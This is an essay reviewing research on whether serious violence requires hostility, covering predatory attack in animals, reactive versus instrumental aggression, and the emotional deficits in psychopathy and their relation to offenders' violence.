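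In cats, stimulation near the middle of the hypothalamus produced an *affective* attack. The forensic psychologist Meloy (2025) lists the signs in *Affective and predatory violence*: the cat's hair stands on end, its back arches, its pupils widen, its ears flatten, and it bares its teeth and claws and makes a lot of noise. Stimulation further to the side produced a *quiet biting attack*, in which the cat crept up silently, low to the ground, and bit. A 1994 review from the National Academies describes cats stalking a rat and biting the back of its neck, as they do when they kill in a field. The rat in these experiments is usually under anaesthetic, so it is very unlikely to have provoked the attack.

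In *Integrated Control of Predatory Hunting by the Central Nucleus of the Amygdala*, Han, Tellez and colleagues (2017) made mice hunt by stimulating part of the amygdala, a structure better known for its role in fear. One pathway from there controlled the pursuit of prey, and another controlled the jaw and neck muscles used for the killing bite. Damaging either pathway disrupted the behavior it controlled.

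Scientific American's *Lasers Activate Killer Instinct in Mice* describes mice that hunted crickets and bottle caps when lasers triggered their hunting instinct. In an empty cage, they held up their paws and chewed on nothing. Ivan de Araujo, one of the researchers, first wondered whether he had made them generally aggressive or just very hungry. But they ate no more than other mice, and when he put them with another mouse, they didn't attack it.

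So an animal can chase and kill with no sign of rage. Predation usually differs from violence within a species, and a defender of the hostility claim could exclude it for that reason, but the two can overlap. *The Role of the Lateral Hypothalamus in Violent Intraspecific Aggression* (Haller, 2018) describes rats with a lasting shortage of stress hormones. They attack the head, throat and belly of other rats without the usual warning signals, and a part of the hypothalamus that normally controls hunting becomes strongly active. Haller thinks these attacks combine the mechanisms of hunting and rivalry, so they may not be calm.

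### The appeal of the hunt

Researchers have differed on whether the quiet attack involves any feeling. Those who study dogs have often classed predation as non-emotional, according to *Emotions and Dog Bites*, because the dog shows little bodily arousal and isn't communicating with its prey, but the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp disagreed.

As a graduate student, Panksepp stimulated the brains of rats and gave them levers to control the current. He told Weintraub, in *Jaak Panksepp Pinned Down Humanity's 7 Primal Emotions*, that the rats repeatedly switched on current that produced stalking and quiet biting, but pressed levers to escape current that produced agitated, angry-looking attacks.

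Panksepp concluded that predation is driven by what he called the SEEKING system, which depends heavily on dopamine and makes animals explore, forage and expect rewards. Alcaro and Panksepp (2011), in *The SEEKING mind*, say that its activity brings feelings of "positive excitement", which they distinguish from pleasure such as that of eating. On this view, a cat stalking a rat feels positive excitement rather than anger.

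Later experiments support the idea that animals are drawn to hunting for its own sake. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Neurocircuitry of Predatory Hunting*, report that mice will poke their noses into a hole to get stimulation of the zona incerta, one of the regions that drive hunting. Stimulating a different pathway makes mice kill crickets and leave them uneaten, so hunger doesn't seem to be the motive. Zhao and colleagues caution that most of these studies activate large groups of neurons at once, which may affect much besides hunting.

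The argument is weakest where it infers feeling from lever pressing, since animals can want a stimulus without liking it. Davis and Montag, who are sympathetic to Panksepp, concede in *Selected Principles of Pankseppian Affective Neuroscience* (2019) that nobody can measure feelings directly, even in humans. People can describe their feelings, though, and patients who receive stimulation in the same system report eagerness and desire. But it is hard to extend this to every animal that hunts. A toad will try to catch a black bar if the bar moves like a worm. The toad may be excited, but nothing in its behaviour seems to require that.

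Panksepp also left the urge to dominate off his list of seven basic emotional systems. According to Davis and Montag, he thought there was too little evidence to include it and regarded dominance as acquired. This complicates Pinker's explanation of despots, which relies on testosterone-sensitive circuits. If animals can learn to dominate, an agent might not need those circuits to become domineering.

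### A robbery and an insult

Most psychologists define aggression as behaviour meant to harm someone who wants to avoid it. This definition excludes some serious harm, such as that caused by the landlord with the faulty boiler, who didn't mean to hurt his tenants. In 1961, Arnold Buss separated angry aggression, where the goal is the victim's suffering, from instrumental aggression, where the goal is something else, such as money. Seymour Feshbach drew a similar line in 1964 between hostile and instrumental aggression.

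Researchers now usually distinguish *reactive aggression*, a response to threat or frustration that typically comes with anger or fear, from *instrumental aggression*, which a person uses to achieve some other goal and which many call "proactive". In *Parsing the Heterogeneity of Psychopathy and Aggression*, Hecht, Berg and colleagues trace the reactive kind to the theory that frustration produces aggression, and the instrumental kind to social learning theory, which holds that people learn that violence brings rewards.

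Classifying a real offence depends mostly on whether the offender planned it, whether he wanted something other than to injure the victim, whether anyone had provoked him, and how agitated he was. Meloy uses ten criteria, including these four. The criteria don't always support the same classification.

Suppose a man spends a week planning to rob a petrol station. He finds out when the cashier works alone, and he borrows a gun, intending only to threaten the cashier with it. The cashier hands over the money. As the robber reaches the door, the cashier calls him a junkie who can't feed his children, and the robber turns round and shoots the cashier dead.

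| Criterion | Reactive | Instrumental | The petrol station |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | None | Hours to years | A week for the robbery, none for the shot |
| Goal | To end the threat | Money, sex, revenge and others | Money, which he already had |
| Provocation | A threat, real or perceived | No immediate threat | The insult |
| Arousal | Intense | Minimal | Probably high, but nobody measured it |

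The offence looks instrumental if it is coded as a robbery, but reactive if the coding starts at the insult, because Meloy counts a perceived humiliation as a threat and the robber gained nothing by shooting. Yet without the plan he would not have had a gun in his hand. If the cashier had also recognised his voice, killing the cashier would remove a witness, which is one of Meloy's examples of a predatory goal, and the robber may not know which motive made him turn round.

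Meloy warns that in court, defence lawyers will want to call most violence affective, while prosecutors tend to argue the opposite. Hecht and colleagues add that motives are hard to infer from an offence file and that a single crime may not be typical of the person who committed it. The same problem affects findings that psychopathic offenders' homicides are mostly instrumental. Hecht and colleagues prefer questionnaires because people can report their private motives, though they can also lie.

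### Scans of twenty-four murderers

If reactive and instrumental killers differ in the way cats' attacks do, their brain activity might differ too. Raine, Meloy and colleagues (1998) used positron emission tomography, which shows how much glucose each part of the brain uses, to compare 15 predatory murderers, nine affective murderers and 41 other people. They expected the predatory group's scans to look fairly normal.

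The affective murderers had lower activity than the comparison group in the prefrontal cortex, which helps people control their impulses. They also had higher activity in deeper regions on the right side of the brain, including the amygdala, midbrain, hippocampus and thalamus. The predatory murderers' prefrontal activity was closer to normal, but they too had unusually high activity in those deeper regions.

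Raine and colleagues suggest that predatory and impulsive murderers both have strong aggressive impulses, but that the predatory murderers have enough prefrontal control to manage them. If that is right, someone who plans violence may have much the same impulses as someone who lashes out, but be better at delaying action.

That reading is plausible, but the scans are weak evidence for it. Nine people is a tiny group, and the scans show the murderers' brain activity in a laboratory, not during a killing. The regions involved also have many functions, so high activity in them doesn't prove that a person feels anything in particular. Meloy, who worked on the 1998 study, still described the imaging research as "very limited" in 2025.

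### Bushman and Anderson try to pull the plug

The psychologists Brad Bushman and Craig Anderson argued in 2001 that their field should give up the distinction between hostile and instrumental aggression. They agreed that the distinction had been useful and that it still captured important features of aggression in other animals. They had two main complaints about applying it to humans.

One complaint was that the distinction confuses *why* people do something with *how* they do it. It treats hostile aggression as automatic and instrumental aggression as controlled, but a man can plan a beating for months because he is furious, and a boy who has learned that hitting other children gets him their toys may do it automatically. The other complaint was that many aggressive acts have several motives, as the shooting at the petrol station may have had.

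*All aggression is instrumental*, a 2017 blog post on the same dispute, goes further and argues that even a person who snaps at somebody in the heat of the moment may be trying to achieve something, such as repairing a damaged reputation. That may well be true, but it doesn't support the hostility claim, because people could still use aggression for a purpose without being angry.

Anderson and Bushman (2002) suggest in *Human Aggression* that the cases are better described by separating immediate goals from ultimate ones. A mugger and a jealous husband may both intend to hurt their victims, but the mugger's ultimate goal is money. All aggression includes an intention to harm, by definition, and that intention doesn't imply that the attacker hates anyone.

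Researchers who keep the distinction mostly treat reactive and instrumental aggression as two dimensions rather than separate categories. People who score high on one tend to score high on the other. Hecht and colleagues accept this but point out that reactive aggression is associated with negative emotion, trouble controlling it, and higher levels of the stress hormone cortisol. Instrumental aggression is associated with lower cortisol, weaker bodily reactions and callousness. The correlation also undermines the distinction less than it may appear to, because it is between people's overall habits, not individual acts. Someone who often hits people in anger may also rob people without being angry.

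In *Towards an Improved Understanding of the Heterogeneity of Violence*, Tapscott tested the distinction on 151 men in federal prison, using their files and questionnaires. Roughly as the distinction predicts, reactive violence was associated with anger, hostile thoughts and alcohol problems, and instrumental violence with childhood maltreatment and expecting good outcomes from crime. But impulsiveness was related to neither kind, even though reactive violence is supposed to be impulsive, which lends some support to Bushman and Anderson's first complaint. The two kinds differed more in what the men wanted and felt than in how much self-control they had.

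### People who enjoy it

People can attack out of enjoyment as well as anger. *Appetitive aggression* is violence that people find rewarding in itself, and much of the research on it comes from interviews with people who have fought in wars. Roland Weierstall and colleagues interviewed Rwandan prisoners accused or convicted of crimes in the 1994 genocide, and some said they had felt a thrill when they were violent. Those who reported more of this thrill tended to have fewer symptoms of post-traumatic stress.

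*Differences in brain circuitry for appetitive and reactive aggression* argues that war can awaken the enjoyment of violence in the general population, and that this enjoyment doesn't depend on a deficit such as a lack of empathy. If so, a soldier who has never been cruel at home might come to look forward to fighting.

Appetitive aggression is unprovoked and people can plan it, so most coding schemes count it as instrumental, but it is also highly emotional. Whether it is *hostile* depends on what the fighter enjoys. Enjoying the enemy's suffering is cruelty, which the hostility claim includes. A fighter who enjoys the chase, the danger and being good at something has a motivation closer to that of Panksepp's rats.

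Revenge can be rewarding too. In 2004, Dominique de Quervain and colleagues scanned men who were playing a game in which a partner could betray their trust and keep the money. When the men punished the partner by reducing his winnings, activity rose in the dorsal striatum, a region involved in reward, and the men with more activity there were willing to pay more to punish. But in a similar experiment in 2008, Kevin Carlsmith, Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert found that people who punished a cheat felt worse afterwards than those who had no chance to, though they had expected to feel better. They also kept thinking about the cheat. So the prospect of satisfaction may motivate people to take revenge even if the satisfaction never comes.

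### Calm at the moment of killing

Meloy makes the strongest claim for violence without feeling. He says people experience little or no conscious emotion during predatory violence. Mass murderers who survive report that they felt nothing during the attack, and witnesses describe attackers as calm and methodical. But witnesses can't see feelings, and a murderer's memory of his own state of mind may be unreliable.

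Even if these reports are accurate, they describe the killing and not what led to it. Meloy's list of predatory goals includes revenge and dominance as well as money. He also cites FBI research in which 62% of a sample of active shooters had spent between one month and two years planning, long enough to nurse a grievance. Much planned violence is therefore hostile, including much of the violence people commit because they think it is right.

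The hostility claim is false, because serious violence can serve a goal that has nothing to do with hostility. A bank robber shoots a guard who is blocking the door. A dealer kills a witness he has never met, because the witness could send him to prison. Special forces soldiers, another of Meloy's examples, train to hunt and kill people for a state, and they needn't hate the people they kill. It is hard to believe that all these cases conceal hatred, and Tapscott's findings give no reason to think they do, since the inmates' instrumental violence was associated with expected gains rather than anger.

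These cases don't refute the claim that serious harm involves feeling, and no human case would. The robber wants the money and is probably terrified, the dealer dreads prison, and the soldier may be proud of his unit. If Panksepp is right, even a quiet attack involves its own kind of eagerness.

Planned violence may require reduced fear. Zhao and colleagues report that some of the hypothalamic cells that make mice hunt do so partly by suppressing the mice's defensive reactions. Meloy similarly observes that when psychotic offenders plan an attack, their delusions can give them a commitment that anxiety and ambivalence would otherwise have undermined.

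## Which emotions are weak in psychopathy, and do they normally restrain harm?

Psychopathic people seem to have less fear, guilt and concern for others, though the evidence is more mixed than popular accounts suggest. Planning an attack seems to be easier for someone who isn't afraid, and easier still for someone who feels no guilt or pity. But psychopathic people do get angry, and they pursue rewards at least as keenly as anyone else. They are therefore an imperfect model of an agent without emotions, although people often picture psychopathic offenders as cold and emotionless.

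### What a psychopathy score measures

Most modern accounts of psychopathy go back to the American psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, who described his patients in *The Mask of Sanity* (1941). His 16 criteria include superficial charm, dishonesty, lack of guilt, absence of nervousness and failure to learn from punishment. Cleckley compared the psychopath to a colour-blind man, because the psychopath can repeat the words for love and horror without knowing what they refer to. In *Are psychopaths moral-psychologically impaired?*, Larsen (2020) traces many later theories to this idea that psychopathic people lack morality because they lack emotion.

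In prisons and forensic hospitals, psychologists mostly use the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), which Robert Hare developed from Cleckley's descriptions. A trained rater interviews the person, reads their file, and scores 20 items from 0 to 2. The usual cut-off for psychopathy is 30 out of 40, though some researchers use 25. The checklist has two factors, each with two facets. The examples come from *Emotional Processing in Incarcerated Men and Women* (Ramos, Lomba and colleagues, 2026).

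| Factor | Facet | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Interpersonal | Superficial charm, grandiosity, manipulation |
| 1 | Affective | Shallow emotion, lack of empathy, no guilt or remorse |
| 2 | Lifestyle | Impulsiveness, irresponsibility, need for stimulation |
| 2 | Antisocial | Poor control of behaviour, early conduct problems, many kinds of crime |

Only the four items in the affective facet are directly about weak emotion, so in principle a man could score zero on all of them and still reach 32. Researchers also distinguish "primary" psychopathy, which involves low anxiety and detachment, from a "secondary" kind in which people are anxious and volatile. Marsh (2013), in *What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?*, points out that psychopathic traits seem to vary continuously in the population, so a "psychopath" is someone with a high score rather than a separate kind of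 person.

The psychologist Christopher Patrick and his colleagues divided psychopathy differently, into three traits, in their triarchic model. *Understanding empathy deficits and emotion dysregulation in psychopathy* (Burghart, Sahm and colleagues, 2024) describes them. *Boldness* is confidence, social assertiveness and calm under pressure. *Meanness* combines weak empathy and few close attachments with exploitation and cruelty. *Disinhibition* means acting on impulse, planning badly and struggling to control one's emotions. Boldness alone would suit a firefighter, which helps explain why some researchers look for psychopathic traits in managers as well as prisoners.

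### Fear

In 1957, the psychologist David Lykken published a dissertation that became famous in this field. The Society for Psychophysiological Research's *SPR Award, 1998* describes two of his experiments. In one, people learned to expect an electric shock after a buzzer, while Lykken measured how much they sweated. Those who met Cleckley's criteria for psychopathy sweated less than the others as they waited for the shock.

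For the other experiment, Lykken built a "mental maze" out of pinball parts. At each of its 20 steps, the player had four choices. One moved the player forward, and one of the three wrong choices gave a shock. The psychopathic players learned the correct route as quickly as the others, but they were worse at avoiding the shocks. This suggests that the prospect of pain deterred them less, even though they were normally motivated to succeed.

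According to Lykken's *low-fear hypothesis*, psychopathic people are born with less fear than average, so punishment does less to teach them how to behave. Later experiments on bodily reactions mostly support this. Marsh cites many in which psychopathic people sweated, startled or frowned less when expecting something unpleasant. *Impaired processing of threat in psychopathy*, a meta-analysis of studies of male offenders, links the weak reactions mainly to Factor 1.

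A weak bodily reaction doesn't prove that a person feels little fear, though. In 2016, Hoppenbrouwers, Bulten and Brazil reassessed the research by separating automatic responses to a threat from the conscious experience of fear. They found evidence that psychopathic people are worse at detecting threats and react to them less, but much weaker evidence that they feel less afraid, as Ramos and colleagues also stress.

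Some evidence concerns the feeling of fear itself. Marsh and her colleagues asked adolescents to describe frightening events in their lives. Those with psychopathic traits reported fewer bodily symptoms than the others, although judges rated their events as no less frightening. Two of the adolescents with psychopathic traits said they had never felt fear. Marsh also retells Hare's interview with a bank robber who couldn't understand why a teller had vomited on the money. When Hare asked how he would feel if someone pointed a gun at him, the robber talked about handing over the cash or getting away. But when Hare asked whether his heart ever pounded, he answered, "Of course! I'm not a robot," and gave sex and fighting as examples.

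Other researchers think the main problem is attention. On their view, psychopathic people can be afraid but tend to overlook danger while pursuing something else. Ramos and colleagues note that psychopathic people have the most trouble avoiding punishment when a task focuses them on rewards, and less when it draws their attention to what they should avoid. If that is right, they can feel fear, but it does little to restrain them once they are focused on a goal.

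Researchers have also counted trouble recognising fear in *other people* as a fear deficit. Stein, Gehrer and colleagues (2024), in *Perception of emotional facial expressions in aggression and psychopathy*, looked for this in 65 men imprisoned for violent offences and 60 other people of similar age. In two of their four experiments, participants searched for one different face among eight. People usually find a fearful face faster than a neutral one, and so did the offenders, whatever their PCL-R score. The offenders were more likely than the other participants to call a face angry when it was an even blend of angry and happy. This bias was related to their self-reported aggression, but not to psychopathy. The experiments found no sign of a large deficit in recognising fear, but they could have missed a small one because only 21 of the men scored 25 or more on the PCL-R.

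Some psychologists now suggest that psychopathic people partly enjoy fear. Schneider, Hofmann and Mokros (2025), in *Psychopathic personality traits are associated with experimentally induced approach and appraisal*, tested this online with 211 members of the public, who responded to frightening and pleasant pictures by moving towards or away from them. People with more Factor 1 traits were somewhat quicker to approach the frightening pictures and rated them less negatively, but were no slower to avoid them.

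"Enjoyment" is a strong word for these results. The average rating of the frightening pictures was 1.8 on a scale from 1 to 7, and even someone two standard deviations above that average would have rated them below 3. Still, if some people find danger exciting, they have an extra motive to do dangerous things as well as less fear to stop them.

### Guilt and empathy

Lack of guilt is partly built into the definition of psychopathy, because PCL-R raters score people on whether they show remorse. Regret gives a more independent test. In a 2016 gambling experiment by Arielle Baskin-Sommers and colleagues, men with higher psychopathy scores felt at least as much regret as others when they learned that a different bet would have paid better, but they gave less weight to likely regret when choosing their next bet. This is rather like the result from Lykken's maze, where the prospect of something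 unpleasant did little to change what people chose, although regretting a bad bet is not the same as feeling guilty about hurting somebody.

Empathy has at least two parts. *Cognitive empathy* is working out what another person feels, and *affective empathy* is sharing the feeling. According to Burghart and colleagues, two recent meta-analyses found that both parts were weaker than normal in psychopathic people, with only a slightly larger deficit in affective empathy. Many researchers have thought that psychopathic people lack only the affective part, which would explain how they can charm and manipulate people they don't care about. But someone can presumably manipulate people well enough without understanding them perfectly.

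### Anger and reward

Anger does not seem to be reduced. Marsh describes Cleckley's and Hare's case studies as full of temper tantrums and attacks made in a rage, and suggests that psychopathic people mostly get angry when something blocks a goal. She also notes that psychopathy questionnaires ask about anger. That is weaker evidence than it seems, because losing your temper raises your score, so the link between anger and high scores is built into the questionnaires.

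Studies that measure anger separately are more useful. In one that Marsh reviews, people with antisocial personality disorder spent several minutes recalling a conflict that had made them furious. Their physical reactions were similar whether their psychopathy scores were high or low. Kjærvik and Thomson (2025, *Sex as a moderator in the associations between psychopathy facets and aggressiveness*) surveyed 419 adults being treated at a Virginia hospital for gunshot, stab and assault wounds. Men with more traits from the affective facet reported more anger, but women did not. Impulsive and irresponsible people of both sexes also reported more anger. These are self-reports collected soon after a violent injury, but they give little reason to think that callous men are calm.

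Reward-seeking also seems to be intact, as Lykken's maze results suggested, but it is less certain that it is unusually strong. *Neuroimaging Metrics of Drug and Food Processing in Cocaine-Dependence* cites several studies in which the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain that responds to rewards, responded more strongly to money or drugs in adults with psychopathic traits. But the findings conflict on which traits matter. *A Systematic Literature Review of Neuroimaging of Psychopathic Traits* describes one study that linked the stronger response to impulsive and antisocial traits, and another that linked it to callous and manipulative ones. Findings on dopamine also conflict. *Born this way?* reports an overactive dopamine system in one study and less sensitive dopamine receptors in another.

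In *A four-factor model of psychopathy assessed via neural reinforcement sensitivity theory*, Dickison, Neo and colleagues (2026) compared questionnaires with recordings of electrical activity in the brain. Their 231 participants answered advertisements in New Zealand for people who were, for example, adventurous, good at conning others, or in trouble with the law. On the questionnaires, psychopathic traits were related to fear, anxiety and reward-seeking much as the researchers predicted. But in the planned analysis, none of the traits was significantly related to the brain measures. People with psychopathic traits describe themselves as eager for rewards, but it is unclear whether their brains respond to rewards unusually strongly.

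Larsen has a simpler argument against the idea of an emotionless psychopath. He argues that people who can't process emotion lose their motivation and more or less stop acting, which psychopathic people clearly don't do. This may not follow, because patients such as the professor who sat in silence opposite his neurologist may have lost their drive rather than their feelings. But the conclusion doesn't depend on that argument, because Hare's bank robber clearly had feelings that motivated him. Psychopathy is mainly useful for studying what happens when the feelings that usually restrain people are weak.

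### How a victim's distress might stop an attack

The psychologist James Blair proposed an influential account of that restraint in 1995. He borrowed the idea from studies of animals, in which a dog that is losing a fight may bare its throat and the winner stops biting. Blair suggested that humans have something similar, which he called the *violence inhibition mechanism*. In a child who hits a playmate to get a toy, it would work like this:

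1. The playmate cries or looks frightened.
2. The sight or sound of distress automatically interrupts the attack, and the child finds the experience unpleasant.
3. After this has happened many times, the child comes to associate hitting with the unpleasant feeling.
4. Eventually the mere thought of hitting someone is unpleasant, even if nobody is crying.

If other people's distress has little effect on a child, the later steps happen weakly or not at all. The child may still learn that adults forbid hitting, but doesn't find the thought of it unpleasant. Blair's theory is purely about restraint, so it doesn't treat this as a reason to hit people. The reason comes from wanting the toy, and later perhaps money.

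The fourth step matters because much harm happens out of sight of the person who causes it. A landlord who leaves a faulty boiler in place doesn't see his tenants' faces when the gas reaches them. The mechanism could restrain him only if he had learned to find the thought of their deaths unpleasant and that thought occurred to him while he was looking at the repair bill.

Blair tested the theory with the *moral/conventional test*. The experimenter describes some acts that hurt people, such as hitting a child, and others that only break a rule, such as talking in class. Participants say whether each act is wrong, and then whether it would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it. Most people, including young children, say that hitting would still be wrong but talking would be fine. Blair reasoned that if victims' distress had never made harmful acts unpleasant to someone, that person would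 treat both kinds of act as simply breaking a rule.

Blair compared ten psychopathic offenders with ten others. The psychopathic group largely failed to make the distinction, as he expected, but they erred in the opposite direction to his prediction, insisting that talking in class would be wrong even with permission. He suggested, plausibly, that they were trying to impress the people who might release them.

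The result has also been hard to replicate. Larsen reports that Blair could not fully replicate it in adults or in children, and that later studies by others found that psychopathic people could make the distinction. In one, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues told prisoners in advance how many of the acts were moral wrongs, so condemning every act would not help. Total psychopathy scores didn't predict how well the prisoners did. By May 2019, other publications had cited Blair's original study 1,723 times, and his two attempts to replicate it 346 and 163 times.

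Other tests of moral judgement have given similar results. Larsen cites a meta-analysis of 23 studies, with 4,376 participants, which found only subtle and unreliable differences related to psychopathy. He doesn't think this disproves the emotional theories, because he thinks psychopathic people have all the usual emotions but feel them less strongly. If so, they would still feel that murder is wrong and worse than theft, and would give the usual answers to yes-or-no questions, but they would differ in *how* wrong they think things are.

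That makes sense, but it makes the theory harder to refute, and Larsen concedes that researchers would struggle to measure such a difference. Tests of judgement may also miss what restrains people, since a man can sincerely judge that robbery is wrong and still rob a bank. People may hold back because they find the act unpleasant when they are about to do it, and a questionnaire about talking in class doesn't measure that.

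Negative emotions can also lead people to do harm. Larsen gives the example of someone who joins in bullying for fear of becoming the next victim. Such a person might behave better with less fear.

### Damage to the ventromedial cortex

Brain injuries offer another way to study restraint, because doctors know roughly what the patients were like before. In 2007, Michael Koenigs, Liane Young, Damasio and colleagues gave moral dilemmas to six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the region where the businessman Elliot was injured. In one dilemma, villagers are hiding from soldiers who will kill everyone they find. A baby starts to cry, and the only way to keep it quiet is to smother it. The patients were more likely than healthy people or people with other brain injuries to say they would smother the baby.

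The patients still had their moral knowledge. They gave ordinary answers when the harm was less direct or the killing was purely selfish. They differed from other people when a direct, personal act of harm would save more lives. Koenigs and colleagues concluded that aversion strongly inclines most people to reject such acts, and that the patients no longer felt enough of it. This fits the idea that emotion restrains harm. But the patients were choosing an option that many philosophers would defend, and the dilemmas were hypothetical.

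In another 2007 experiment, Koenigs and Daniel Tranel had similar patients play a game in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. The patients rejected more unfair offers than other people did. So an injury that made them more willing to sacrifice a baby in a story doesn't seem to have made them calmer or more calculating when somebody treated them badly.

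Several theorists have argued that a fault in the same part of the brain causes psychopathy. Deming, Griffiths and colleagues checked this in *Psychopathy and medial frontal cortex* (2024) by reviewing 101 brain-scan studies of the ventromedial region and two neighbouring ones. Of the studies' 1,573 statistical tests for a relation with psychopathy, 85.4% found none. Of 222 tests relating total psychopathy scores to ventromedial activity, 15 found less activity in more psychopathic people and seven found more. The significant results were scattered across the region.

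If psychopathy had nothing to do with these regions, about 5% of tests would be significant by chance. The actual figure was nearly 15%, so there may be a weak effect somewhere, or journals may prefer to publish positive results. *Exploring the neural correlates of (altered) moral cognition in psychopaths*, an earlier meta-analysis, did find lower activity in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex and the amygdala. But it looked for places where reported effects converge, a method that gives little weight to studies that found nothing.

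The null results have also been easy to overlook. In *The Neuroscience of Psychopathy Has a Spin Problem*, Larsen reports that he and his colleagues counted 791 results from studies of brain structure in people assessed with the PCL-R, and that about 64% were null. But in the 45 review articles from the same period, on average only 9% of the results mentioned were null.

This evidence makes it risky to treat Koenigs's patients as a model of psychopathy, or to cite a brain scan as proof that an offender cannot feel. It doesn't show that psychopathic people feel normal guilt or pity, because a psychological difference may not appear on a scan as a consistent difference in one region.

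### Autism and alexithymia

Research on autism suggests that weak empathy doesn't cause violence by itself. Autistic people often find it hard to tell what others are thinking or feeling. In a 2017 study of nearly 300,000 young people in Stockholm, Ragini Heeramun and colleagues found that autistic people at first seemed to have more convictions for violent crime than others. But once the researchers took account of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and conduct disorder, which often occur alongside autism, autistic people had slightly fewer.

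However, autism mainly affects the cognitive part of empathy. In 2010, Alice Jones and colleagues compared autistic boys with boys who had psychopathic tendencies. The autistic boys had trouble working out what other people were thinking, but they cared about people they might hurt. The boys with psychopathic tendencies could work out what others were thinking but cared less about hurting them. Blair had also found in 1996 that autistic children can pass the moral/conventional test. So it seems people can misread others quite badly without becoming dangerous to them, as long as they still care. The comparison can't show what happens when someone doesn't care.

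*Alexithymia*, or difficulty identifying and describing one's own feelings, is a different kind of emotional problem. Burghart and colleagues gave questionnaires to 315 members of the public and 50 offenders in a German forensic hospital. The offenders had far more psychopathic traits, but their average alexithymia score was almost the same (47, compared with 46 for the public). After adjustment for age, sex and education, they didn't report significantly less empathy either.

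That is weak evidence that difficulty identifying feelings is not what sets offenders apart. The researchers didn't record what the patients had done, so it's unknown whether any of it was predatory. People with alexithymia may also be poor judges of how well they know their own feelings. In both groups, people with more psychopathic traits tended to have more alexithymia, which statistically accounted for part of the link between psychopathy and low empathy. Alexithymia may therefore contribute to a lack of empathy in some people without making them violent.

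The comparisons with autism and alexithymia count against the idea that an empathy problem of any kind leads to violence. But indifference to other people's suffering may still make violence more likely in someone who already has a reason for it. A proper test would compare people who differ in how much they care about others but not in how angry, impulsive or eager for rewards they are. Psychopathic offenders are a poor group for this test because they often differ from other people in several of these ways at once.

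## Is it coldness that makes psychopathic people more violent?

Psychopathic offenders tend to be callous and impulsive and to have long criminal records, and any of these might explain why they are more violent than other people. Many psychologists have thought coldness matters most, and their best-known evidence comes from a study of killers.

### The crimes of 125 killers

For *In Cold Blood* (2002), the psychologists Michael Woodworth and Stephen Porter examined the crimes of 125 men in Canadian prisons for homicide. Because killers often have mixed motives, the researchers rated each killing as purely reactive, primarily reactive, primarily instrumental or purely instrumental. A killing is purely reactive if a husband strangles his wife in a rage on discovering an affair, and purely instrumental if he plans her death for the life insurance. The middle ratings are for cases such as a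 planned robbery in which the robber also loses his temper.

Reidy, Shelley-Tremblay and Lilienfeld (2011), in *Psychopathy, reactive aggression, and precarious proclamations*, break down the results. Of the killings by psychopathic offenders, 60% were purely instrumental, 33% were primarily instrumental and 7% were purely reactive, which makes 93% instrumental in total. The instrumental share for the other offenders is usually quoted as 48%, but the breakdown implies only 28%, probably because it leaves out men with middling psychopathy scores.

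Porter and Woodworth found a similar difference in 2007 among 50 imprisoned killers. About 89% of the killings by psychopathic men were mainly instrumental, compared with 42% of those by the other men. Both groups tended to describe their violence as more provoked than it was, but the psychopathic men exaggerated more, so relying on interviews alone would probably have hidden some of the difference.

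These figures count against the hostility claim, because they suggest that many people kill for a purpose and without a strong emotional reaction beforehand. They are much weaker evidence that coldness makes people violent. Everyone in the sample had killed somebody, so the study could compare kinds of killing but could not measure how often psychopathic men kill. If coldness only stopped men from killing in anger, the instrumental share of their killings would rise even though they killed fewer people.

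Woodworth and Porter also looked at only one crime per man, and someone who planned a murder may also have started dozens of bar fights. Woodworth and Porter suggested that psychopathic men might show "selective impulsivity", lashing out when little is at stake but controlling themselves when they could go to prison for life. Reidy and colleagues are sceptical, because psychopathic people usually seem bad at taking punishment into account, as in Lykken's maze.

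### Counting the same crime twice

The psychopathy scores are also a problem. Suppose a drug dealer shoots a witness. A psychologist reads about it in his file and gives him two points for callousness. A researcher then reads the same file and codes the shooting as instrumental. If this happens often enough, callousness and instrumental violence will be correlated partly because the psychologist and the researcher counted the same crime.

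Psychologists call this *criterion contamination*, meaning that the measure meant to predict an outcome already contains information about it. Camp, Skeem and colleagues (2013), in *Psychopathic Predators?*, point out that the PCL-R manual mentions "cold-blooded murder" in its guidance on the interpersonal and affective items, as well as schemes and scams for money, sex or power. A rater who follows the manual will therefore tend to give higher Factor 1 scores to men who have committed instrumental crimes.

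Factor 2 has a similar problem, because it includes early behaviour problems and a varied criminal record. Past violence usually predicts future violence well, so a high Factor 2 score may predict an assault partly because it reflects earlier ones.

Nobody knows how much of Woodworth and Porter's result comes from contamination. Contamination doesn't affect what they found about the killings, since a murder for insurance money is instrumental whatever the murderer's PCL-R score. But it makes it harder to say that the murderer's personality explains the murder.

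### Three fights per prisoner

Camp and colleagues tried to keep the two kinds of rating apart. One team interviewed 158 men in Nevada prisons and scored them on the PCL-R. The men also completed the Psychopathic Personality Inventory (PPI), a 187-item questionnaire that doesn't explicitly ask about crime. (Scott Lilienfeld, one of the researchers, helped to develop the PPI and receives royalties from it.) The PPI has three main scales:

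- *Fearless Dominance*: social confidence, calm under stress and a taste for risk.
- *Impulsive Antisociality*: rebelliousness, selfish scheming, blaming others and failing to plan.
- *Coldheartedness*: a lack of guilt, empathy and similar feelings.

About three months later, a different team asked each man to describe the three most serious physical conflicts of his life, then used his answers and prison records to rate his motives. Most of the conflicts were reactive rather than cold. The team judged 59% clearly reactive, 14% primarily reactive, and 27% mainly or clearly instrumental. Anger and a wish for respect were much more common motives than money.

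The results are correlations, written *r*, which measure how closely two things go together, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect one. A negative correlation means that one tends to fall as the other rises. Camp and colleagues also calculated correlations with other traits held constant, which roughly means comparing men who differ in one trait but have similar scores on the rest. This can't fully separate callousness from impulsiveness, but it comes closer than comparing psychopathic offenders with everybody else.

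The researchers expected men with high Factor 1 scores to be the ones who used violence instrumentally, but instrumental violence was related to Factor 2 (r = .21 with Factor 1 held constant) and hardly to Factor 1 (r = .05 with Factor 2 held constant). The affective facet, which measures weak emotion most directly, had no significant relation to instrumental violence. Among men with similar scores on the other three facets, those with weaker emotions were somewhat less likely to have fought for material gain.

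To explain why impulsive men would commit more instrumental violence, Camp and colleagues suggest that people with long criminal careers have more occasions for it. Robbery is itself instrumental violence, and a burglary can lead to it if the owner comes home. Poverty may also lead people into such crimes, because they can't get money in other ways.

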